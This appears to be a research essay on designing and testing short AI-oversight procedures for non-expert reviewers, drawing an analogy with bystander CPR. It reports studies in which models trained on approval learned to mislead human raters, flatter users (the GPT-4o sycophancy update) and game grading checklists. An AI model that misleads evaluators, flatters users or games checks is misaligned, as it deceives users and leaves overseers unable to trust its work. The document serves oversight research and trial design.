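Developers train language models partly on people's ratings, so that the models produce more of the answers people rate highly. If raters can't tell correct answers from convincing wrong ones, this training rewards both.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people could judge a model's work before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The training used automatic stand-ins for human approval, including two versions for the reading questions.

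| Task | Reviewers' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that reviewers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, specialised training signal | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general training signal | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' work was barely more correct after training, but reviewers approved it more often. In one of the reading experiments, reviewers were wrong more than half the time after the models were trained. Reviewers used their full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it, so a procedure that only made them more diligent would not have solved the problem.

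These figures probably exaggerate what ordinary training does. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, ICLR Blogposts) reports serious flaws in the experiment. In the reading task, the training setup cut the passages so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in roughly 87% of cases. The automatic judge scored the answers without access to the passage. When Chandna and colleagues corrected this for one of the two reading setups and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was gaming the judge.

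They didn't repeat the tests with human reviewers, and they corrected only one of the three setups. Changing the model and a few other details stopped the gaming even with the shortened passages, so the shortening can't fully explain it. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they question how strongly ordinary training brings out that behavior.

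In a LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team replied that they had withheld the passage from the judge on purpose, because real people with limited time can't check every answer against a long document. This is a weak defence of the claim that standard training misleads people, but it makes the experiment more relevant here. A non-expert with a two-minute checklist also can't see most of the evidence. If the results hold up, they suggest that training on such a person's approval favours answers that sound right, whether or not they are. The corrected version of the experiment suggests that a model can learn to answer correctly when its judge has access to the evidence.

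Something similar happened with ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of its main models, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several changes probably contributed, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are about as short as a review can be. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company launched the update anyway and began withdrawing it within days.

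*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found the same conflict between approval and honesty in an experiment. After training on approval, a model got the highest satisfaction rating for more than 80% of its answers. On one of the study's tests, it also used empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and true but misleading statements more often than before.

### Do checklists protect against this?

An AI model can learn to satisfy a checklist while its answers get worse in other ways, though a checklist might seem harder to game than a general impression of quality. Developers now train models on checklists, usually called rubrics, with a second AI system marking each item. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared a medical model's answers before and after such training. Strong AI judges using the checklists preferred the trained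 model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but without a checklist the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

When a weak model graded answers during training on medical questions, a panel of stronger judges rejected 39% of the newly earned points early on and 65% later. With a better grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Non-expert reviewers are presumably closer to the weak grader.

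*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result for small models that answered medical questions. Training raised their checklist score from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered their score on a separate set of criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. Doctors wrote these criteria, which test whether an answer gets the decision right for the particular patient. When told "My baby has a fever", a trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case. The untrained model's answers were cautious but also flawed, since they left a lot out. AI judges applied the doctors' criteria, so these results are not direct evidence about human reviewers.

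The two studies give different causes, which have opposite implications for shortening a checklist. Mahmoud and colleagues blame what the checklists omit. In their checklists, about 90% of the points rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% rewarded it for being correct or avoiding a fault. If they are right, a shorter list is more dangerous because it omits more. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to adding up points, which lets a model make up for one vital failure with many trivial successes. If that is the main cause, a short list of essential items that must all be met could be safer than a long list.

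Some evidence supports both. Grouping the items so that a model earned points only for a complete group raised the score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to about 35 without changing the checklist's wording. A fuller redesign raised it to 36.8. Both scores are still far below the model's starting score. Length gave no protection in Mahmoud's study, where the checklists had about 26 items per question.

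Training on checklists doesn't always do damage, either. It improved the models' writing, for reasons that remain unclear. Developers have other defences. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in a checklist before training starts, and describes another method that leaves out random items at each step so that a model never trains on the same list twice.

The best reply to the whole objection is that a model can adapt to a check only if the results are used to train it. When a user refuses a command on their own computer, that refusal may never be used in training. A company can also keep its reviewers' verdicts for testing and train on something more reliable. When Wen and colleagues trained models directly on whether the work was correct, the models misled people far less often. But the developer decides how to use the verdicts, and the reviewer usually can't find out.

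### What a short review has to beat

The break-even formula compares a short procedure with a full one that people sometimes get wrong. In AI review, people always have a third option, accepting the AI system's answer.

Suppose the system is right 90% of the time. A full review raises this to 96% when the reviewer does it properly and lowers it to 84% when they do it badly, because they reject good answers. A short review leaves it at 90%. The two reviews are equally accurate on average when (90 − 84) / (96 − 84), or 50%, of reviewers do the full review properly. If only 40% do, the full review averages 88.8%, so the short review is better.

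But accepting every answer also gives 90% and takes no time. The short review beats a botched full review only because the botched review did damage, which having no review would have avoided. A short review therefore has to beat the full review as people actually perform it, and also beat accepting every answer by enough to justify the reviewer's time. In Recchia's experiment, people with a list of suggested checks scored slightly lower than they would have by deferring, so a procedure with that result would fail to beat acceptance, however badly people performed a longer one.

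CPR passes the second test easily because the alternative to compressions is usually death, so bystanders can make many mistakes and still be useful. The same tolerance for mistakes therefore doesn't apply to a reviewer whose AI system is usually right.

The calculation changes if some errors are much worse than others. Suppose that one of the system's 10 wrong answers in every 100 would do as much harm as 50 ordinary mistakes. Accepting everything causes 59 units of harm, 9 from the ordinary mistakes and 50 from the disastrous one. A short review that catches the disastrous answer but turns 5 good answers into ordinary mistakes reduces the harm to 14 units. That review is clearly worth having, even though it lowers accuracy from 90% to 86%. A short review is therefore easiest to justify when it looks only for a few recognisable disasters.

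Accepting whatever the AI proposes may not be the only easy alternative to a short human review. Anthropic's automatic check blocked far more of the dangerous commands than its human testers refused. Where such a check exists, a short human review is useful only if it improves on the check alone.

All of these quantities can change whenever a developer updates the model. A short review that passed both tests last year may fail them now, either because the system makes fewer errors or because its errors are harder to spot.

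### Where the comparison holds best

The comparison works best when trouble is visible, delay can do harm, stopping is easy to undo and the reviewer has someone to call. For example, a coding agent might start deleting folders its user never mentioned. The user doesn't need to understand the code to see that something is wrong. They can stop the agent and ask a colleague, and if it was a false alarm they have lost a few minutes. Investigating first would give the agent time to delete more. If the user stops the agent before reading its explanation, the decision also doesn't depend on how convincing that explanation is.

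A simple instruction to stop an AI system works only if stopping is harmless, as a few minutes of unnecessary compressions nearly always are. Stopping may cause harm if the system is driving a car or is halfway through changing a database. The stop button also has to work, and someone has to be watching. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command that they could see, so even in the most favourable cases the resemblance to CPR is only a reason to test a short procedure.

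The comparison is weakest for paid raters who compare two medical answers. They can't see the fault in an answer, they usually have nobody to ask, and they may never learn whether they were right. Their verdicts also go directly into training the next model.

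## What should a short oversight procedure for non-experts contain, and how should it be tested?

In a short procedure, non-experts should look for a few warning signs. If they see one, they should put the AI system's decision on hold, save the record and pass the case to someone qualified. They shouldn't have to decide whether the AI is right. Nobody appears to have compared such a procedure with both a thorough check and accepting the AI's answers unchecked, so an organisation that wants to use one should run that trial first.

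### What corresponds to chest compressions?

Chest compressions require no medical knowledge, but many suggested checks on AI do require expertise. Opening a cited source, for instance, only helps a reader who can tell whether it supports the answer. Anyone can stop the system, though, by pressing a button marked "hold".

But stopping an AI system doesn't help in most cases. If the system is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who stops it at random delays 19 good decisions for every bad one. Dispatchers avoid this problem with compressions by asking two questions first, and most of the people these questions single out are in cardiac arrest. A reviewer needs a similar filter, based on signs that a non-expert can see and that are much more common in wrong decisions than in right ones.

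Suppose an office issues 1,000 AI decisions a week and 50 of them are wrong. Clerks who look for warning signs hold 150 decisions for a specialist to check, including 30 of the wrong ones. At 20 minutes each, the checks take 50 hours, compared with 333 hours for all 1,000 decisions, and 120 people wait for a decision that was already right. Checking 150 decisions chosen at random would also take 50 hours, but would find only seven or eight of the wrong ones. The clerks are useful only if the decisions they hold include clearly more errors than a random sample of the same size. The office can test this by having specialists check a random sample alongside the held decisions.

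Giving CPR to someone who doesn't need it usually causes little more than some discomfort. Holding a benefit payment can leave someone unable to pay rent, so the procedure should define "hold" for each kind of decision. When the AI proposes to cut a payment, holding means that the claimant keeps receiving the old amount. When it proposes to award one, holding keeps money from someone who is probably entitled to it. Clerks should therefore be quick to hold cuts but should rarely hold awards. If the rules permit, the office could also pay a doubtful award and check it afterwards.

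The reviewer should save the record before doing anything else with the case, because questioning the AI or correcting an entry can change what the specialist later sees. The office can also use the saved records to learn which warning signs pointed to real errors and which only caused delay.

Reviewers also need an easy way to reach the specialist. ILCOR advises against keeping public defibrillators in locked cabinets, which owners often do for fear of theft. Most studies found that under 2% of the devices were stolen, missing or vandalised, while two simulations found that extra security made people significantly slower to fetch one. A long form, or a rule that a manager must approve every referral, would slow reviewers in a similar way. Managers who fear that clerks will refer too many cases should measure how often this happens before adding such steps.

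### Someone on the line

Untrained bystanders can do compression-only CPR partly because a dispatcher coaches them. ILCOR strongly recommends that dispatchers give CPR instructions and that their centres use a standard method for recognising cardiac arrest. It also suggests that centres track how well dispatchers recognise arrests and look for ways to miss fewer of them. An office could similarly run a specialist helpline and record both the calls it answered and the errors it failed to catch.

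Dispatchers normally can't see the patient, so live video seems an obvious improvement. *Outcomes of audio-instructed and video-instructed dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Bielski, Böttiger and colleagues, 2022) pooled two Korean studies of 3,822 cardiac arrests. With video guidance, 22.3% of patients left hospital alive, compared with 10.7% with voice alone.

That gap is far larger than any in the dispatcher trials, and much of it probably has other causes. Both studies used past records rather than random assignment. The video patients were about five years younger on average. About 34% of them had a heart rhythm that a defibrillator can correct, compared with 18% of the others, and patients with such rhythms are much more likely to survive anyway.

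The benefits of video look more modest in simulations. In the trials that Bielski and colleagues pooled, people pressed 108 times a minute with video and 91 times with voice alone. Video brought the rate into the recommended range, but people didn't press significantly deeper. *Video-Assisted Versus Audio-Assisted Dispatcher Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation for Optimizing Compression Quality* (2025) combined 15 simulation trials with 1,556 participants and found much the same. A randomised trial in real emergencies, listed in Syfrah's copy of a trial registration, may provide better evidence. Some services are already trying video. AACE's *Improving CPR through the UK’s first use of live video* describes a pilot in the east of England, where advanced paramedics have staffed a video desk since September 2025.

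Researchers have tried many other ways to improve the call, including metronomes, simpler wording and verbal encouragement. The Red Cross counts 11 kinds of intervention across 31 studies, most of them tested in three studies or fewer. ILCOR concluded that the evidence on these additions, including video, didn't support even a "good practice statement", its term for advice that rests mainly on expert opinion.

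Strong evidence supports the ordinary phone call but not the refinements to it. An office that copies this arrangement should first make sure a specialist answers quickly, and only then spend money on screen sharing or chat tools. Screen sharing could help a clerk more than video helps a bystander, because the clerk may not know which detail to read out, but this is a guess.

An AI system could also take the dispatcher's place. Researchers first tested general-purpose models, which handled the basic steps of CPR well but missed important elements, according to the Safar Center. They then built ChatCPR, the AI coach for bystanders, from dispatcher training materials. UC San Diego still describes the work as a proof of concept. An AI coach for clerks would presumably need the specialists' own materials too. It would also be a poor safeguard if it made the same mistakes as the system under review.

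### A machine that makes the diagnosis

An automated external defibrillator makes the hardest judgment for the rescuer. The rescuer sticks two pads on the patient's chest, and the device reads the heart's rhythm and permits a shock only if a shock could correct it. ILCOR advises dispatchers to ask about a defibrillator once CPR has started. If there isn't one at hand, a lone rescuer keeps compressing, but if more than one rescuer is present, the dispatcher should explain where to find one.

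The closest counterpart in AI review is an automatic check with a definite answer. Ordinary software can recalculate a benefit from the applicant's income and household size, and hold the decision if its amount differs from the AI's. Anthropic's automatic check on its coding agent is less certain because it missed some of the dangerous commands in the company's test.

Engineers can build a reliable defibrillator because doctors know which heart rhythms respond to a shock and there are recordings with known answers to test the device on. If an office has rules that clear, it should automate the check instead of training clerks to do it. Otherwise, the AI system may at least be able to provide a confidence estimate for each case, so that only the doubtful ones go to a person.

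### What untrained reviewers add to doubtful cases

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this kind of routing in an online experiment with people untrained in the task. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each right answer. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true.

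In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's estimate. They were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3%. The averages were similar because people did better than the AI when it was unsure and worse when it was more confident. When the AI's estimate was 50%, no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time, but when it was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed it. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its estimate was 50%.

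The researchers used these results to predict the best division of labour, then tested five options on new participants. Each person judged eight statements under each option.

| Who decides, and what people see | Accuracy | Average human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides clear cases, people decide the rest and see its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides clear cases, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
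| People decide everything and see its estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough estimates | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything without its estimate | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

Sending only the doubtful cases to people was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. It was also 2.6 points more accurate than having people decide everything with the AI's help, and it took less than half the time. This is one of the few experiments in which untrained people clearly did better than simply accepting the AI's decisions.

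When people decided only the doubtful cases, seeing the AI's estimate made almost no difference (0.2 points, P=0.44), which is unsurprising because an estimate near 50% contains little information. An organisation that routes cases this way could leave the estimate out. If people must decide every case, they should see the estimate, and a rough version with three levels seems to work as well as the exact number.

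People did worse than the AI on the clear cases mainly because they were too confident in their own findings. Of the statements they marked as certainly false, 29% were true. According to Agarwal and colleagues, participants gave the AI's estimate about the right weight, so a general warning not to trust the AI would probably have made their answers worse.

A serious drawback of routing by confidence is that nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes. A statement rated at 80% is false one time in five, but under the best option the AI still marks it as true. In a quiz where all mistakes count equally, such mistakes are no worse than any others, but a benefit office may care most about a confident, mistaken refusal that leaves a family without money.

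The probabilities also have to be accurate. Agarwal and colleagues had about 42,000 statements with known answers to adjust them with, and few offices have anything similar. The EDPS warns that automated systems often can't reliably assess their own limits. Even a system that detects its own uncertainty may carry on unless someone has built in a rule for handing over to a person.

Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best option sent far fewer statements to people than before, though still a substantial share, and was only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. An untrained reviewer who sees only cases where a strong model is uncertain may therefore add very little. This is a reason to choose cases by what is at stake as well as by the AI's uncertainty.

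Reviewers seem to prefer checking some of an AI's decisions to checking all of them. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave workshop participants with a background in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical weaknesses and for borderline grades. The workshops recorded participants' opinions, so they don't show that selective checking caught more errors.

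### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes uses of AI that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights as "high-risk", its strictest category for permitted uses. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, includes some systems that control access to essential public services in this category. The overview also gives applications for public benefits as an example of where it can be hard to tell whether an AI system has treated someone unfairly.

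Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) summarises the abilities overseers need. They must understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard or override its output, and stop the system. The oversight measures must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting.

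Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

Neither duty applies to benefit systems yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, moved the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The starting date for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

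One reason for the postponement is that the technical standards aren't ready. The law presumes that a system complies if it meets an official standard, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, so an office can't yet look up what competent oversight of a benefit system involves.

A short procedure probably can't meet the duty of competence by itself, because Article 26 concerns the person doing the oversight as well as their instructions. A clerk can follow five steps perfectly without understanding the system's limits. However, an office could reasonably divide the work. A trained specialist would be the overseer, who decides the doubtful cases and studies the system's overall performance. The clerk would help find the doubtful cases and would need only enough competence for that smaller job.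 This argument fails if there is no specialist, or if the specialist is too busy to look at what the clerks send. It is also untested, since courts can hardly have ruled on duties that don't apply yet.

Authority is easier to provide, because the office can let clerks hold any decision and promise not to blame them if the AI turns out to have been right. The EDPS cites a case of oversight without authority, in which the English exams regulator used an algorithm in 2020 that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

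The EDPS's 2025 guidance suggests a standard for oversight, though it offers no legal interpretation. Oversight is "meaningful" if it improves the system's decisions and isn't just a formality, and "effective" if it has a real benefit, such as preventing harm or making decisions fairer.

Paperwork can't show either of these. Langer and colleagues point out that an auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether someone has warned the overseer against trusting AI too much. An office could satisfy that item with a short talk. The alternative is to have overseers work for a set time and count the errors they catch, which costs more and requires people who know how to run experiments. Langer and colleagues favour combining the two. For a short procedure, the error count matters more, because the obvious objection to such a procedure is that it achieves nothing.

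### A clerk who reviews benefit decisions

In a hypothetical office, an AI system reads claims for housing support and proposes to award, refuse, change or stop a payment. A clerk with no technical training has to approve each decision. The clerk knows the office's forms but can't recalculate an entitlement or explain how the system works.

Before the clerk sees a case, ordinary software recalculates the payment. It sends the case straight to a specialist if its amount differs from the AI's, if the AI reports low confidence, or if the decision would cut or stop a payment or require repayment. The clerk handles all other cases in five steps.

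1. Read the claim before opening the AI's decision, and look for anything on the specialist list below. This step comes first so that a hurried clerk who does only one thing does the most important one. It also gives the clerk a chance to notice a problem before the AI's explanation makes it seem unimportant.
2. Write down three facts: who lives in the household, what income they report and what they are asking for. Copying facts requires no knowledge of benefit law. It also gives the clerk an independent basis for comparison, which most second checks in hospitals lack.
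3. Open the AI's decision and compare its facts with the three on paper. A layperson can see that the claim mentions three children and the decision mentions two. The clerk doesn't have to work out what difference the third child makes.
4. If a fact differs, or the claim is on the list, hold the decision and save the claim, the decision and the AI's reasons as they are. Nothing goes out to the claimant in the meantime, and any existing payment continues.
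5. Send held cases to a specialist, with one line on what prompted the hold. Release the others with a note that a person has compared the facts but has not checked the entitlement. The note is there because claimants and colleagues may otherwise assume that someone has checked everything.

The clerk must send a claim to a specialist in any of these cases:

- The claimant's income records conflict with the income they declared.
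- The claimant describes hardship that they can't document.
- The claimant has no money for food, may lose their home or is in danger there. The clerk phones these cases through on the same day, because a delay could do more harm than a wrong decision.
- A document is missing, unreadable or in a language the clerk doesn't know.
- The claimant has attached a letter or explained something that the form has no box for.

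The EDPS gives the first two cases as examples of welfare claims that a system should hand over to a person. The others are judgments about where an AI system is likely to go wrong or do serious harm, and an office should revise them when it has data. If the list sends 40% of claims to specialists, it saves little work. A sign that almost never leads to a correction should come off the list, unless the rare corrections prevent very serious harm.

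This procedure can miss cases where the AI gets the facts right but applies the wrong rule, such as treating a student as ineligible when an exception applies. The recalculation catches this only if someone has programmed the exception, and the clerk won't catch it. Specialists should therefore also check a random sample of the released decisions, perhaps 20 in every 1,000. If they find this mistake twice, the office can add a question about students to the clerk's list, much as dispatchers ask whether a patient is breathing *normally*.

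### Testing it

The trial should assign clerks at random to one of three groups. The first uses the short procedure. The second uses a full procedure, in which the clerk checks every document, works through the eligibility rules with the handbook and then compares the result with the AI's decision. The third has no procedure and accepts the AI's decisions by default, but its members may hold any that seem wrong. The trial doesn't need a group that accepts every decision, because such a group would catch no errors, raise no false alarms and take no time.

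Randomising clerks is better than randomising cases, because a clerk who has learned the specialist list can't forget it when the next case calls for plain acceptance. Agarwal and colleagues were able to have each person work under all five options because the options differed only in what appeared on the screen.

Every clerk reviews the same 200 copies of closed cases over a week, so no claimant suffers if a clerk approves a bad decision. Ten of the cases contain seeded errors, which are faults planted to see who catches them. One case in 20 is low enough that clerks can't expect a fault every few minutes. If faults were much more common than in real work, the trial would make checking look more worthwhile than it is.

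The choice of seeded errors could easily decide the result, so someone who didn't write the short procedure should select them, ideally from decisions that claimants overturned on appeal. The selection should include errors that the warning signs can't reveal, in roughly the proportion found in real decisions. The errors should also be spread across the week to test whether clerks catch fewer on Friday than on Monday.

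Specialists should check the other 190 cases too, because if some benefit decisions labeled correct are wrong, a clerk who rightly flags one will be recorded as raising a false alarm. Agarwal and colleagues reviewed 50 statements from their carefully curated database. They disagreed with the official answer for three and found too little information to judge another three.

The trial has three outcomes:

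- The share of seeded errors that clerks miss, both as a simple count and weighted by the harm each would have done.
- The share of correct decisions that clerks hold.
- The time spent on each case by clerks and specialists together, because a procedure that saves the clerk five minutes and costs the specialist twenty isn't short.

The test should measure success by how many errors clerks catch, since completing more checklists may not help them catch more. In the HeartRunner trial, more bystander CPR brought no clear gain in survival. The analysis should also keep every clerk in their assigned group, even those who soon give up on the full procedure, as the dispatcher trials did with callers.

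The number of clerks depends on the difference the office wants to detect. Suppose that the full procedure catches 40% of the seeded errors and the short one 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.4)²

which comes to about 385 reviews of seeded errors. That would be 39 clerks with ten errors each, if every review were independent. They aren't, because a careful clerk tends to catch most of the ten and a careless one few. If the correlation between one clerk's results is 0.1, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9. Each group then needs about 732 reviews, or 74 clerks, and the three groups together need 222.

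Most offices can't spare 222 clerks for a week, so several would have to run the trial together. Detecting a difference of 5 points instead of 10 would take nearly 300 clerks in each group. Agarwal and colleagues could detect differences as small as 1.4 points, but with 80,000 judgments from online workers who received small payments. A pilot with 20 or 30 clerks would show whether the assumed catch rates and correlation are realistic and which steps clerks misunderstand.

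The office should decide before the trial what result would justify the short procedure. A reasonable rule would require the short procedure to let through no more harm than the full one, or only slightly more if it saves a lot of time. It would also require the decisions that clerks hold to contain several times as many errors as a random sample of the same size. If the short procedure meets only the first requirement, the office should drop both procedures and have specialists check random samples instead.

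A good result applies only to the AI system tested. After each major update, the office can repeat the trial with fewer clerks and new cases, seeded with errors like those the new version makes.
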